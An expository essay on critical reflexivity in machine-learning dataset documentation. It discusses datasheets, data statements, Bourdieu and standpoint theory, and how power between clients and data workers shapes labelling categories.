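# Critical reflexivity in machine-learning dataset documentation

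## What dataset documentation asks, and of whom

Dataset documentation is the written record that accompanies a machine-learning dataset. Most of it consists of answers to standard questions about why the dataset was made, what it contains, how the material was gathered and labelled, and how others may use it. The dataset's creators usually write the answers. Research groups have proposed many templates since 2018 and disagree about how far the questions should go.

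A machine-learning program learns a task from a collection of examples called a dataset. *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2020) adopts a definition of a task as an input, an output and an expected mapping between them. In speech recognition, the input is a recording and the output is a transcript. People can define a task in words or treat a dataset of input-output pairs as the definition. The program gets only the pairs, so if they are a poor sample of the task described in words, it learns the sample instead of the task. Developers also use datasets to test programs. A test drawn from the same source as the training examples has the same gaps, so a good score can hide them.

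### How people make a dataset

Waseem and Hovy built a set of labels for about 19,000 tweets to study the automatic detection of hate speech. This small dataset has an unusually full history, which Bender and Friedman (2018) reconstructed with Waseem's help in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*.

The researchers first framed the task as deciding whether a tweet contains hate speech, and of what kind. To find tweets, they asked members of feminist Facebook groups for search terms, read the results, and added more terms based on their own intuition. They also collected the timelines of some people who used the terms often. As a result, about 23% of the tweets are reactions to a single Australian television show, *My Kitchen Rules*, whose initials were among the search terms.

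The project then recruited 1,065 crowdworkers to label the tweets through CrowdFlower, a platform for small paid tasks. It separately recruited sixteen people for their understanding of intersectional feminism, partly to see whether expert annotators would label differently. The labels were published online, where anyone can download them and use them to train a hate-speech detector. The tweets came from more than 1,500 accounts, and nobody approached the account holders.

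Engineers also clean most datasets at some point, standardising spelling, replacing names with placeholders, or throwing out items with missing values. This limits what anyone can do with the data later. For example, text reduced to word counts is no use for a task in which word order matters.

The literature has terms for the people in this story. The researchers were *dataset creators*, the people or organisations that decide what a dataset contains and how it is labelled. When they went to CrowdFlower, they were also *requesters*, clients that order data collection or labelling from another company or from crowdworkers. The crowdworkers were *data workers*, people who collect, clean or label data for pay. The account holders and anyone the tweets were about were *data subjects*, the people whom data describe or from whom data are taken.

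In industry, the requester and the data workers often work for different companies and on different continents. Miceli, Yang and colleagues (2021) use "requesters" for computer vision companies that outsource the collection, segmenting and labelling of images to specialist firms. For *Documenting Data Production Processes*, Miceli, Yang and colleagues (2022) spent two and a half years with two such firms, one in Buenos Aires and one in Sofia. They caution that the roles are less distinct in practice than in documentation templates. An annotator may help write the labelling guidelines, for instance, and so take on part of the creator's job. Datasets also keep changing after release, while a document describes them at one moment.

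Datasets need a written record partly because many are too large to read, and partly because much of what matters about them is not in the data. Paullada and colleagues describe an attempt to rebuild ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs, by following its documented procedure with images from the same period. The new version had different statistical properties, mostly because the two teams had combined several workers' answers into one label in different ways. Different thresholds for agreement among workers produced vastly different datasets. On this view, labelling is interpretive work, and the finished label does not show how much interpretation went into it.

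### The datasheet

The best-known template is the datasheet. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2020), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, took the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. They circulated a first draft in March 2018 and published the final text in 2021. One of their reasons for proposing datasheets was a test of three commercial programs that classified faces by gender. The programs were nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men but misclassified as many as 33% of darker-skinned women. Gebru and colleagues compare a bias in a dataset to a faulty capacitor in a circuit, whose effects spread through the whole system.

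A *documentation prompt* is a question or field in a template for dataset creators to complete (not an instruction typed into a language model). The final text of *Datasheets for Datasets* has 57 prompts in seven groups, which roughly follow the life of a dataset. Each group ends with an invitation to add other comments.

| Group | Prompts | Subject matter |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | 4 | The dataset's purpose, its makers and its funders |
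| Composition | 16 | What each item is, how many there are, errors and gaps, whether the data identify people or reveal sensitive facts about them |
| Collection process | 12 | Methods and dates, who did the work and for what pay, ethical review, notice and consent |
| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | 4 | Changes to the raw data, and whether the raw data survive |
| Uses | 6 | Past uses, possible uses, and uses to avoid |
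| Distribution | 7 | Who will receive the dataset, and under what licence or restrictions |
| Maintenance | 8 | Who looks after the dataset, how corrections reach users, limits on keeping personal data |

The questions are plainly worded. The first is "For what purpose was the dataset created?", and a later one is "Are there tasks for which the dataset should not be used?" For data about people, creators also say whether those people agreed to let the team gather and use the data. If they did, the creators reproduce the exact wording of the agreement. Creators may skip questions that do not apply.

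Gebru and colleagues state two main aims. Users of a dataset should get the information they need to decide whether it suits their purpose. Creators should reflect carefully on how they make, distribute and maintain it, including their assumptions and the potential harms. The instructions on timing serve the second aim. Creators should read the prompts before they collect any data and write most of the answers afterwards, so that they can still change the plan if they cannot answer a question comfortably. A team that first opens the template on the day of release can inform its users just as well, but can no longer collect the data differently.

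This second aim is also why Gebru and colleagues opposed automation. They concede that automatically filling in the datasheet would be convenient, but object that nobody would have to think. In *Data Statements*, McMillan-Major, Bender and Friedman (2024) similarly want their own template filled in by hand because, they say, automation tends to distance an author from the data.

The objection still has force, even though automation has improved greatly since. *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 systems that use language models to read the paper introducing a dataset and fill in Croissant, a machine-readable format with 30 fields. Twenty of those fields concern responsible-AI matters such as collection methods and limitations. The systems did worst on the responsible-AI fields that need long answers, which a reader has to piece together from several parts of a paper,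 and Arda and colleagues judge current systems far from reliable there. Better models may well close that gap, but they cannot extract information that a paper doesn't contain. In the 102 papers that human annotators checked, 35.6% of the responsible-AI entries had no answer anywhere in the paper. Even a perfect extractor would serve only the datasheet's users, because it would not lead the dataset's creators to reflect any more than before.

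Gebru and colleagues revised the prompts over about two years, trying early versions on two existing datasets and with product teams at two large American technology companies. They reworded prompts to discourage a bare yes or no. They deleted a separate section on legal and ethical considerations because teams were more likely to answer such questions when they were scattered among the practical ones. After lawyers read the draft, the researchers also replaced direct questions about regulatory compliance with factual ones, so that creators would not have to make legal judgments. These revisions showed that the placement and phrasing of sensitive questions mattered, well before anyone proposed adding more of them.

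Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that creators cannot foresee every use of a dataset and that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains. They add that datasheets take time to write and that organisations would have to change their incentives to allow for this work. They also suggest that creators of datasets about people may need help from anthropologists or sociologists. The proposal has still been popular. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) reports that it has more than 2,000 citations, but also notes that recent studies find machine-learning documentation often inconsistent and incomplete.

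### Data statements

At about the same time, Bender and Friedman designed the *data statement*, a template for documenting language data. They modeled it on the descriptions of participants that psychologists and medical researchers include in their papers. Language researchers did not usually include such descriptions. Surveys of papers at two conferences, in 2009 and 2015, had found that between 33% and 81% did not even name the language they studied, which always appeared to be English.

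To show what can go wrong, Bender and Friedman imagine a hospital in Abuja that adopts an American system for spotting disease outbreaks in tweets. The component that identifies English was trained on edited American and British text, so it discards most local tweets as non-English. With a data statement for that component, the hospital's technicians could have anticipated the problem.

The template distinguishes three groups of people. *Speakers* produced the language, in speech or in writing. *Annotators* assigned the labels or made the transcripts, and they include the people who wrote the labelling guidelines. *Curators* chose what to include by selecting documents, search terms or interviewees. Bender and Friedman ask for the age, gender, race or ethnicity, native language and socioeconomic status of speakers and annotators, because a person's background affects how they use language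 and how they perceive other people's. They also ask about disordered speech for speakers and relevant training for annotators. Authors can give ranges where details might expose someone in a small group.

The template treats curators differently. The first of its nine parts, the curation rationale, covers which texts they chose and why, but their own demographics come up only as an example of what an author might put under "Other". The statement for the hate-speech tweets, for example, describes the sixteen expert annotators in some detail: three men and thirteen women, aged 20 to 40, most of them native speakers of Danish, with their ethnicities and income classes. It gives only country of residence for the crowdworkers and cautious guesses for the account holders. The entry under "Other" is "N/A", so the statement explains how the researchers picked their search terms but gives no comparable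 details about the researchers themselves.

The template has changed twice since. In May 2020 Bender, Friedman and McMillan-Major ran an online workshop where 38 practitioners from 16 countries drafted statements for their own datasets. Participants interviewed each other about the data, which drew out details that people writing alone had left vague. The organisers then compared the result with the datasheet, question by question. Version 2 had fifteen parts, including new ones on limitations and on ethical review.

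Version 3 of the data statement schema has seventeen parts, including new ones for distribution and maintenance. McMillan-Major and Bender (2024) phrase its questions in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements* so that they can be used either to plan a dataset or to describe a finished one. The schema replaces "speakers" with "language users", which includes people who sign. The community in question now determines which demographic categories are appropriate, and the first version's fixed headings remain as suggestions. Authors also report funding, conflicts of interest, and how they set pay for annotators and language users. The header gives the curators' names, affiliations and roles, but there is still no part for their demographics.

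### Which further questions

The last two formats on the usual list are shorter. *The Dataset Nutrition Label* (Holland, Hosny and colleagues, 2018) introduces a label, modelled on food packaging, that gives a standard overview of a dataset's "ingredients". *The Dataset Nutrition Label (2nd Gen)* (Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues, 2022) ties what the label displays to the reader's intended use. *Data Cards* (Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson, 2022) describes structured summaries, developed with teams at a large technology company, that cover 31 aspects of a dataset for readers with different levels of expertise.

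A creator who completes a datasheet will have named the funder, stated what the data workers were paid, and described how people consented, if they did. She does not have to explain who chose the categories or whether data workers or data subjects could have objected to them. Nor does she have to describe the history of the institutions whose records she used, or consider how her own training and social position made some choices look obvious. Researchers disagree about which of these further questions, if any, a template should ask. Some argue that documentation should cover them. Others reply that the questions are too vague to answer consistently and take time, that answering honestly is risky for the respondent, and that no auditor could check the answers.

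## Transparency, reflection and critical reflexivity: the distinction and the argument

The Child Affective Facial Expression set (CAFE) is a collection of photographs of children showing emotions. *Do Datasets Have Politics?* (Scheuerman, Denton and Hanna, 2021) presents it as one of the more careful datasets in computer vision. CAFE's creators got explicit consent from the children's parents and went through ethical review. They describe the children as racially and ethnically diverse and list five groups: Caucasian, African American, Asian, Latino and South Asian.

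A template could include several questions about that list, such as the datasheet's "Does the dataset identify any subpopulations?" CAFE's creators could answer by naming the five groups and counting the children in each. That answer would serve *transparency*, which means making facts about a dataset available to people outside the team that made it.

The question "What harms might follow?" takes more thought. Suppose a company trains a program on the photographs and sells it to schools to spot unhappy pupils. The program might misread one group of children because the set has few pictures of them. A creator who imagines this before release can collect more pictures or advise against using the set this way. This is *reflection*, which means thinking about one's own choices and their likely consequences. She can do a great deal of it without wondering about the five groups themselves.

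*Critical reflexivity* means examining how social position, disciplinary habit and power shaped one's choices, including the choices that seemed self-evident. A dataset's creator might ask who decided that its racial and ethnic categories exist, and who could have objected. She may discover that she cannot remember making a choice. The team may have taken the list from a form the university already used. Perhaps nobody knew where to put a child with an Asian mother and a Latino father, so somebody picked a group, and the parents never saw the label.

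Transparency, reflection and critical reflexivity are harder to tell apart in a finished document than their definitions suggest, because any of the three could produce the same sentence. If a dataset's creator writes "we took the categories from an admissions form and did not ask the parents", she has published a fact about the dataset, just like a head count. The terms describe the work a person must do to answer a question. The datasheet is meant to encourage transparency and reflection, but none of its prompts requires critical reflexivity.

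### Bourdieu's three sources of bias

Critical reflexivity has its roots in sociology. The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu wanted his colleagues to study themselves with the tools they used on everybody else. He thought this could reduce three kinds of bias, according to Miceli, Yang and colleagues (2021), who apply his work to datasets in *Documenting Computer Vision Datasets*.

One bias comes from a researcher's place in society (her class, gender and ethnicity). Another comes from her place in a discipline, with its traditions, current fashions and the way its institutions run. The last, which Bourdieu called the intellectualist bias, comes from the habit of looking at the social world as a spectator. A researcher with this habit treats her interest in a problem as purely scientific, as though her salary, rivals and upbringing had nothing to do with it. In *Sociology as Socioanalysis*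 (1990), an essay on Bourdieu's study of academics, Loïc Wacquant calls this bias "inherent in the scientific gaze", which would mean that good intentions will not remove it.

For bias in machine learning, discipline may matter more than social background, which the word "bias" usually brings to mind. Bourdieu and Wacquant (1992) describe a discipline as a *field*, a network of positions that differ in how much money, prestige or expertise they command. They cautiously compare it to a card game. The players oppose one another, sometimes ferociously, but by playing they agree that the game is worth playing, and they give the game and its stakes "a recognition that escapes questioning".

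Machine-learning teams have made an agreement of this sort when they compete for the top score on a benchmark, a dataset that a whole community uses to compare programs. They may disagree about methods, but a higher score is meaningful only if everyone accepts the benchmark's labels as the right answers, and few of the competitors have much to gain from doubting them. A researcher could reflect at length on her class and gender and still miss this assumption, because all her colleagues share it whatever their backgrounds. Guttormsen and Moore (2023), in *‘Thinking About How We Think’*, use Bourdieu in a similar way for research on international business. They consider the researcher's social background too limiting a focus and want a reflexivity that goes beyond it.

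### Standpoint theory and the "who questions"

Feminist scholars reached a related view in a different way. *Standpoint theory*, for which Miceli and colleagues cite Dorothy Smith, Patricia Hill Collins and Sandra Harding, starts from the claim that what people can easily come to know depends on their social position. It adds that people disadvantaged by an arrangement often notice things about it that its beneficiaries miss, because the beneficiaries seldom have to think about it. Most standpoint theorists think people must work to gain this insight, usually with others in the same position.

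In *The Power Chapter*, the first chapter of *Data Feminism*, D'Ignazio and Klein (2020) apply this to people who work with data. They coin the term "privilege hazard" for the difficulty people in comfortable positions have in recognising harm to others. Their example is Joy Buolamwini, a Ghanaian-American graduate student at MIT, who found that the face-analysis software for a class project could not detect her face. It detected her lighter-skinned collaborators, a face she had drawn on her hand, and finally a white mask she put on. She then found that the faces in a dataset widely used to test such software were 78% male and 84% white, an imbalance that people whose faces the software detected had no reason to look for.

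D'Ignazio and Klein define reflexivity as the ability to reflect on one's own position within the "matrix of domination" and to take responsibility for it. Collins's term covers four places where power operates: laws, the bureaucracies that administer them, culture, and everyday experience. For voting, examples could be a law that lets only men vote, an office that removes names from the voter roll, a pamphlet with the message that women don't need a ballot to clean a sink, and a queue that costs an hourly worker half a day's pay.

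D'Ignazio and Klein put the idea into practice with a set of "who questions". Who does the work of data science, and who does not? Whose goals come first, and whose do not? Who benefits, and who is overlooked or harmed? In chapter 2 of *Data Feminism* they ask "Who makes maps and who gets mapped?" about a redlining map of Detroit, one of the maps that helped keep home ownership, and the wealth it brought, for white people. A datasheet has no equivalent to the second half of each question, about the people who had no part in the work.

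Four years later, Klein and D'Ignazio (2024) made money central to their analysis in *Data Feminism for AI*. They had written their earlier book before they had to reckon with what they now call the near-total "capture" of AI research by corporations. One of their examples is software that rates would-be tenants by their eviction, arrest and credit records. A landlord with such software can learn almost everything about a tenant, who has no comparable way to find out whether the landlord has a history of unfair evictions. A more diverse team of engineers would not by itself change this imbalance, and a template that covered only the creators' backgrounds would not reveal it, because it comes from who buys the product and what they want from it.

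### Reflexivity as collective work

Miceli and colleagues apply each of Bourdieu's three levels to datasets. The first is social position. The people who collect and label images often come from much poorer places than the clients who order the work, and the researchers use interviews and observation at two outsourcing companies to ask how this affects a worker's ability to question an instruction. At the level of the discipline, they want documentation to expose assumptions of computer vision, such as the belief that race and gender are fixed categories that anyone can identify from a face. The third level, the detached gaze, shows in terms such as "raw data" and "ground truth", the field's name for labels it treats as correct. Both terms suggest that practitioners simply found their data, whereas Miceli and colleagues want practitioners to recognise that they made it.

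They insist that none of this is personal introspection. One practical reason is that no one person could write the full account alone. A client may know why it wanted certain categories, an annotator knows which images did not fit them, and a manager knows how the team settled the awkward cases.

Another reason follows from the idea of a field. Bourdieu and Wacquant hold that people see the field from their own position in it, so someone who examines only herself still does so from that position. She needs others in the field to tell her how it looks from their positions. A reviewer of Bourdieu's work wrote in La Vie des idées (2022) that solitary self-examination can quickly become self-indulgent, and that a researcher can stage it, deliberately or not, to show that she in particular is ideally placed to be objective.

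*The Human Labour of Data Work* (2025) illustrates what a joint effort involves. The team behind World Wide Dishes, a dataset about food from many countries, wrote down their thoughts while building it, from November 2023 to April 2024. Four months after data collection ended, nine of them produced structured reflections, and the researchers then analysed the whole record as a group. This took far more work than filling in a form. It also depended on colleagues being willing to write frankly for one another, which a client and its contractor may not be.

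Miceli and colleagues call the topics of existing documentation templates "necessary but insufficient". They find the datasheet's question about subpopulations helpful, but a creator who discloses that her dataset has racial categories has not said what she assumed about race or how much the categories leave out. Naming the creators and stating what data workers earned reveals little about who could overrule whom.

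To support this argument, they compared six published approaches to documentation, including the datasheet, the data statement and the Dataset Nutrition Label, on seventeen topics. Five of the six describe what the dataset contains. Only one covers the production setting and its hierarchies, only one covers how people settle discrepancies in the data, and only one covers the reasons behind the labelling categories.

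This comparison shows that topics are missing, but a template could cover them with ordinary factual prompts, such as "Who chose the labels, and why these?" Miceli and colleagues think more is needed because people come to see decisions that rest on unequal power as self-evident, and so do not think to write them down.

### The argument in four premises

Put together, these writings support an argument for adding reflexive questions to documentation templates. It has four premises:

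1. The decisions that make a dataset depend partly on the social position of the people who take them and on who has power over whom.
2. Factual questions miss the decisions that creators take for granted.
3. If a template asks about such decisions directly, creators can and will report them.
4. The answers improve the dataset, the way people use it, or the chances of holding its creators to account.

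The argument needs all four claims to be true. If the first is false, there is nothing of this kind to report, and if the second is false, a good datasheet already captures it. The third and fourth are predictions about what happens when somebody asks, and only trials with real creators can test them. Existing datasets and papers contain evidence for the first two.

### Do position and power shape datasets?

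Labels can depend on who does the labelling. In *Principle: Consider Context*, the sixth chapter of *Data Feminism*, D'Ignazio and Klein describe SAFElab, a group at Columbia University that uses tweets by young people in Chicago to study gang violence and help prevent it. Its head, Desmond Patton, is Black, grew up in Chicago and had worked for years in many of the same neighbourhoods. Even so, at first he did not understand what the young people were saying.

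The group hired young people who had once been involved with gangs to label part of the data and train social-work students to label more. One tweet used the word "kill", and an outsider would probably have marked it as a threat, but the young experts helped the researchers see that it referred to a song by a Chicago rapper. Scheuerman and colleagues cite a study by Patton's group that found the same result on a larger scale. Annotators who knew gang life labelled tweets significantly differently from those who did not.

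Power can be harder to spot in the data. The Clery Act requires American colleges to publish yearly figures on campus crime, including sexual assault. In 2016 three journalism students at Emerson College noticed that small, wealthy Williams College seemed to have an epidemic of sexual assault, while the much larger Boston University had strikingly few cases. They compared the figures with anonymous surveys, consulted experts and interviewed survivors, and found that the truth was closer to the reverse.

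Many of the colleges with high figures for reported assaults were putting more resources into supporting survivors. Colleges count their own cases and have strong financial reasons to keep the count low. Survivors who expect stigma or disbelief often do not report. So the figures partly measure how a college treats people who report an assault.

Not every dataset depends heavily on who made it. When a laser measures the distance from a camera to a wall, the operator's class and nationality can hardly affect the number. But personal taste does enter in unexpected places. "SUN RGB-D", which introduces a dataset of indoor scenes, describes a computer mouse on the floor as "unrealistic".

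The first premise is therefore well supported for datasets that classify people or interpret what they say and do, which are the datasets its proponents worry about most. For other datasets, it holds to varying degrees. A template with the same questions about power for both kinds of dataset would waste some dataset makers' time.

### Do factual questions miss what matters?

Sometimes answering a factual question is enough to prevent a mistake. In 2014 the news site FiveThirtyEight reported that kidnappers had taken more than 3,608 young women in Nigeria in the previous year, and it soon had to retract the story. The journalists had used GDELT, a huge database built from news reports, and had counted each report as a separate kidnapping. D'Ignazio and Klein found that even the database's documentation did not make clear what was being counted. The datasheet includes a question about what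 each item in a dataset represents, and a clear answer would have prevented the mistake.

The campus figures are a harder case. Their datasheet could correctly state that colleges report the number of assaults each year, and a parent who used the figures to choose a safe college might still choose the wrong one. She needs to know why a college might prefer a low number and why a survivor might stay silent. D'Ignazio and Klein welcome datasheets but say there is "further to go" on the inequalities that affect how people collect data.

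Two examples can't show how common such gaps are. Denton, Hanna and colleagues (2020), in *Bringing the People Back In*, argued that critics had concentrated on what datasets contain and paid less attention to the histories and values behind them. They proposed a research programme to find out how and why people created particular datasets, and whose values influenced the choice of data. The content analysis by Scheuerman and colleagues came out of this programme.

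The researchers began with 50,694 computer-vision papers. They used the papers' keywords to list the field's tasks, sampled papers for each task, and traced the datasets they used. After following up further references, they had a list of 487 datasets. They selected the 13 with more than 4,000 citations and drew another 100 at random, keeping the proportions of datasets about faces, bodies and other things. The 113 datasets came with 114 publications, because ImageNet had two. The dates ranged from 1994 to 2020.

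For each dataset, the researchers recorded 95 variables, such as whether the documentation described the annotators. They also collected statements in which the dataset's creators said or implied what makes data good, and sorted these into themes. From the themes and from what the documentation left out, they concluded that the field favours four values at the expense of four others.

| Favoured | Neglected | Some of the evidence |
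|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Care, meaning slower and more considerate treatment of data subjects and data workers | 4 of the 63 papers that used human annotators report whether the annotators received pay |
| Universality | Contextuality, meaning fit to a particular time, place or use | Papers rarely discuss where in the world their pictures of objects come from |
| Impartiality | Positionality, meaning openness about where creators and annotators stand | 5 of the 63 papers give any demographic details about annotators |
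| Model work | Data work | 97 of the 114 papers present a new algorithm, and on average 41% of a paper's paragraphs describe the dataset |

*Positionality* is a person's place in social, institutional and intellectual relations, as it bears on what that person notices and decides. PASCAL VOC, a well-known set of labelled photographs, is a good example of how the papers overlook it. Its creators called the data very "unbiased" because the photographs came from people's personal collections and no vision researcher had taken or chosen them. This is reasonable as a claim about one kind of bias, because researchers might well choose pictures that suit their programs. But the photographers also had reasons for photographing one thing and not another. Bourdieu's detached spectator makes the same mistake when he assumes that having no research purpose means having no point of view.

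In PASCAL VOC, one of the organisers checked each annotation for accuracy after the annotators had finished. Any project needs a check like this, and it catches real mistakes. But where an annotator and an organiser read a picture differently, the organiser's reading stands and the dataset contains no record of the annotator's.

Some papers explained their choices better. The paper introducing the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, a face dataset, gave reasons for its data selection and acknowledged that using two gender categories was a limitation. Labeled Faces in the Wild, which introduced another face dataset, stated that no distribution of faces is naturally right for every purpose. Such explanations can evidently fit in an ordinary technical paper. Still, Scheuerman and colleagues found that papers did not explain why they used particular identity categories to represent human diversity.

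Some parts of the analysis are easier to trust than others. Anyone can check the count of papers that mention pay, but "efficiency over care" is a judgement, and the researchers did not measure *inter-rater reliability*, how consistently independent assessors score the same material. They argued that coding required an understanding of how people develop datasets, so individual cases would be open to dispute. To compare their judgements, each researcher coded five random datasets from the others' shares, and they discussed the disagreements. They also published the codebook and the coded data so that other teams can repeat the coding.

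All three worked at Google while they did the study, and they acknowledge that computer-vision researchers might describe the field's values differently. They consider their explicit position a strength. It probably helped them notice what insiders overlook, but it helps less in establishing what insiders care about. The theory and the evidence are also not fully independent, since Alex Hanna co-authored the content analysis, the research programme it belongs to, and the paper by Miceli and colleagues.

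Omissions are also hard to interpret. Scheuerman and colleagues treat what a paper leaves out as a sign of what its creators do not value. But they also report that papers devoted only to datasets were hard to publish, so a creator might have cared a great deal about her annotators and cut the paragraph about them to make room for an algorithm. That would still support Bourdieu's point about disciplines, because the field's publishing norms would have shaped what was recorded, but it would not show that she took anything for granted.

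The study's main limitation as evidence for the second premise is the age of its datasets. Half of them are from 2011 or earlier, and the first draft of the datasheet appeared in 2018, so most of the creators had no standard questions to answer. The study therefore shows what creators leave out unprompted, while the premise is about what they leave out when asked only for facts. A plain datasheet would close several of the gaps in the table, since it already includes a question about what data workers earned. It probably wouldn't supply the missing reasons for identity categories, because no datasheet prompt requires them.

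So the second premise holds for the current templates, but perhaps not for factual questions in general. If creators know why they chose their categories, one more factual prompt will elicit the reason. If they no longer notice that there was a choice, they will give no real answer or write "standard categories", and something closer to the joint examination that Miceli and colleagues describe would be needed. The content analysis cannot show which is the case, because creators who were not asked for a reason would give none either way.

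### The objection from objectivity

Scheuerman and colleagues advise dataset creators to embrace reflexivity "rather than attempting to remain impartial". Many scientists would find this alarming, because much of science's authority rests on methods that make a result independent of the person who produces it. Dataset creators compare several annotators' answers for this reason. Critics might object that if a label depends on who assigned it, the remedy is a better procedure, and that a paragraph about the annotator's background only invites readers to judge the work by its author. The demand for reflexivity also seems endless, because a person examines her own assumptions from a social position, which somebody would then have to examine too.

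Miceli and colleagues stress that Bourdieu did not want to undermine objectivity, and that he considered reflexivity a "necessary prerequisite" of scientific inquiry. On his view, a researcher who knows how her discipline influences her can better correct for it, just as an astronomer who knows her telescope's faults can correct her measurements.

In *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology* (1993), Harding went further and argued that the usual standard of objectivity is too weak. Repeating an experiment in a second laboratory can expose a bias that only the first laboratory has, but no number of repetitions will expose a bias that both share. Her "strong objectivity" requires researchers to examine the investigators as critically as the thing under investigation, and to start from the lives of people whom the institutions in question push to the margins, because those people are less likely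 to share the bias. Researchers still have to test the resulting claims against evidence rather than treat these people's opinions as final.

Impartial procedures work well for labels, but they cannot test the categories annotators are given. Suppose five annotators sort photographs of faces into five racial groups and agree almost every time. Their agreement shows that they understood the instructions in the same way, but not that five was the right number of groups, since the instructions fixed that number before they began. An annotator who would have used seven groups, or none, had no way to say so. Impartial procedures remain useful wherever annotators are free to differ, so reflexivity supplements rather than replaces them.

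Scheuerman and colleagues similarly cite the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson to argue that values are present in all science and that taking a particular position does not make research less reliable or less empirical. A team that decides to study children's faces because it cares about children may still label them incorrectly.

The worry about an endless demand is harder to dismiss, and it is a bigger problem for Bourdieu than for Harding. If researchers examine themselves, even as a group, they may all miss the same thing, or put on the kind of performance that the reviewer in La Vie des idées warned about. Harding's version brings in people from outside the group, which gives the examination a provisional stopping point, though it does not guarantee an answer. The two approaches would also lead to different prompts. A template based on Bourdieu might include a question about what a creator's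 discipline takes for granted, which almost any thoughtful paragraph would answer. One based on Harding might include a question about which people outside the team saw the categories before the team fixed them, and what changed as a result. A creator who had consulted nobody could not answer that question truthfully without admitting it.

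## Power: who sets the categories and who can object

A dataset creator can show her categories to people outside the team and hear no objections because some of those people depend on her for their pay. A *power asymmetry* is a relation in which one party can set terms, categories or pay that the other cannot effectively contest. A data worker may be free to email questions to a client, but she cannot contest much if asking too many means losing the next job.

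### Bias and power

Researchers usually discuss faulty datasets in terms of bias. Miceli, Posada and Yang (2021), in *Studying Up Machine Learning Data*, argue that this often hides a question about power. They quote a definition of data bias as a systematic distortion, measurable by comparing a dataset with reference samples from other sources. Under this definition, there must be a correct version of the data, and somebody has to decide what it is.

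In 2015 Facebook cancelled the accounts of hundreds of Indigenous users in North America because its algorithm flagged names with several words or unusual capital letters as not real. An engineer who sees this as bias would add more Indigenous names to the training data so that the algorithm accepts these users. Miceli and colleagues agree that this approach isn't wrong, but Facebook would still decide which names are real. The approach leaves open who should make that decision and whether Facebook needs a real-name policy at all.

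They make a similar complaint about research on "worker bias", which tries to find and correct for distortions in the people who label data. Such research assumes that data workers are free enough to put their own opinions into the labels. One worker they interviewed, Melba, was a retired Venezuelan whose monthly pension was worth about one US dollar, too little for half a dozen eggs. She supplemented it with small labelling tasks on an online platform. Platforms can ban workers who ignore instructions, so someone in her position has a strong reason to comply.

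The argument goes too far when it concludes that data "always remains biased". If every dataset is biased, the word no longer separates good datasets from bad ones. The commercial programs that misclassified so many darker-skinned women had a measurable fault, and more photographs of such women would probably have reduced it. It seems better to ask separately how far a dataset departs from its stated target and who chose that target. When an oppressive government uses an accurate face-recognition system, only the second question reveals a problem. Miceli and colleagues themselves want researchers on bias and researchers on power to work together more.

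### How the client's categories reach the annotator

The best evidence on who chooses the target comes from fieldwork at the two outsourcing companies in Buenos Aires and Sofia. In 2019 the Buenos Aires company had about 200 data workers, mainly young people from slums and other very poor neighbourhoods. The Sofia company had three salaried employees and about 60 freelancers, all refugees and migrants from the Middle East. Both do "impact sourcing", which means hiring people from poor or vulnerable groups and selling their work at low prices.

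*Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) is based on several weeks of observation at these companies and 24 interviews. In one job in Sofia, annotators labeled photographs of the kind people keep on their phones. They drew a box around each face, marked it as male or female, put it in an age band and chose one of seven ethnicities: Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino or "Afroamerican". Most of the annotators did not clearly fit any of these seven categories themselves.

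Ali, who managed the project, called the work easy because the client's email contained all the necessary information. No annotator had asked him about it. When the team was unsure about a label, it asked the client, and the company's founder, Eva, said "we usually obey everything that they say". (All the names of workers and managers are pseudonyms.)

A job in Buenos Aires was close to an experiment in letting annotators set the categories. The client asked them to count and classify vehicles in a video of a petrol station but did not specify the classes. The annotators settled on cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans, then wondered whether an SUV was a car and whether ambulances needed their own category. The freedom made them uneasy, and according to the company's quality analyst, they tried to guess what the client would value most. However, the client was testing several companies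 before awarding a contract, so the company had to please it to win the work. Annotators with a secure contract might have used the freedom differently.

Miceli and colleagues interpret these cases with Bourdieu's concept of *symbolic power*, the authority to impose meanings that other people accept as natural. On this view, annotators accept that the client has the right to decide, and then stop seeing the categories as anybody's decision. Elisabeth, a reviewer in Buenos Aires, was sure of her reading of some data until a client corrected it, and she then concluded that she had been wrong.

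The workers may have accepted the categories, but there are other explanations. Many people in Sofia gave their interviews in limited English, and the researchers noticed that some of them over-simplified their answers. Employees may also say the work is fine when their boss has let the interviewer in. The interviews don't show whether workers accepted the categories or were being careful, and the difference matters for documentation. The joint examination that reflexivity's proponents want might lead workers who have never doubted the categories to question them, but workers who already have doubts first need to know that voicing them is safe.

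In *Data Annotation for Computer Vision*, a Lamarr Institute summary for general readers, Miceli and Schuessler make the stronger claim that differences in power shape computer-vision datasets much more than annotators' subjective views do. The fieldwork shows how clients constrain annotators, but nobody compared the strength of the two influences. When annotators at the Sofia company labelled car damage inconsistently, managers intervened with "alignment meetings", so the annotators' own interpretations still influenced the labels.

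### Thirty interviews on documentation

*Documenting Computer Vision Datasets*, the 2021 paper that applied Bourdieu's levels to datasets, used the same fieldwork to study what companies write down. Miceli and colleagues drew on thirty interviews, sixteen of them in-depth interviews with data workers and managers at the two companies. The other fourteen were expert interviews: four with managers of large data-processing companies in Kenya, India and Iraq, six with computer-vision practitioners in Germany, Spain and the United States, and four at the original two companies about the role of clients. The 2020 and 2021 papers share sites and some interviewees, so they are closer to one body of evidence than two independent studies.

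The study found that, of the organisations involved, the client has the most say over the categories and over how much anyone documents. The interviewer asked Anna, an intern assessing the Sofia company's social impact, what might lead to more transparent documentation. She replied, "If the customer demands it," but she had never heard of a customer doing so.

Companies document their work to preserve know-how, improve their methods, hold one another to agreements, and tell outsiders what a dataset contains. A datasheet mainly serves the last purpose. That purpose came up only in Sofia, where the company had released two free datasets as part of its marketing. Most commercial datasets never have outside users who would need a datasheet.

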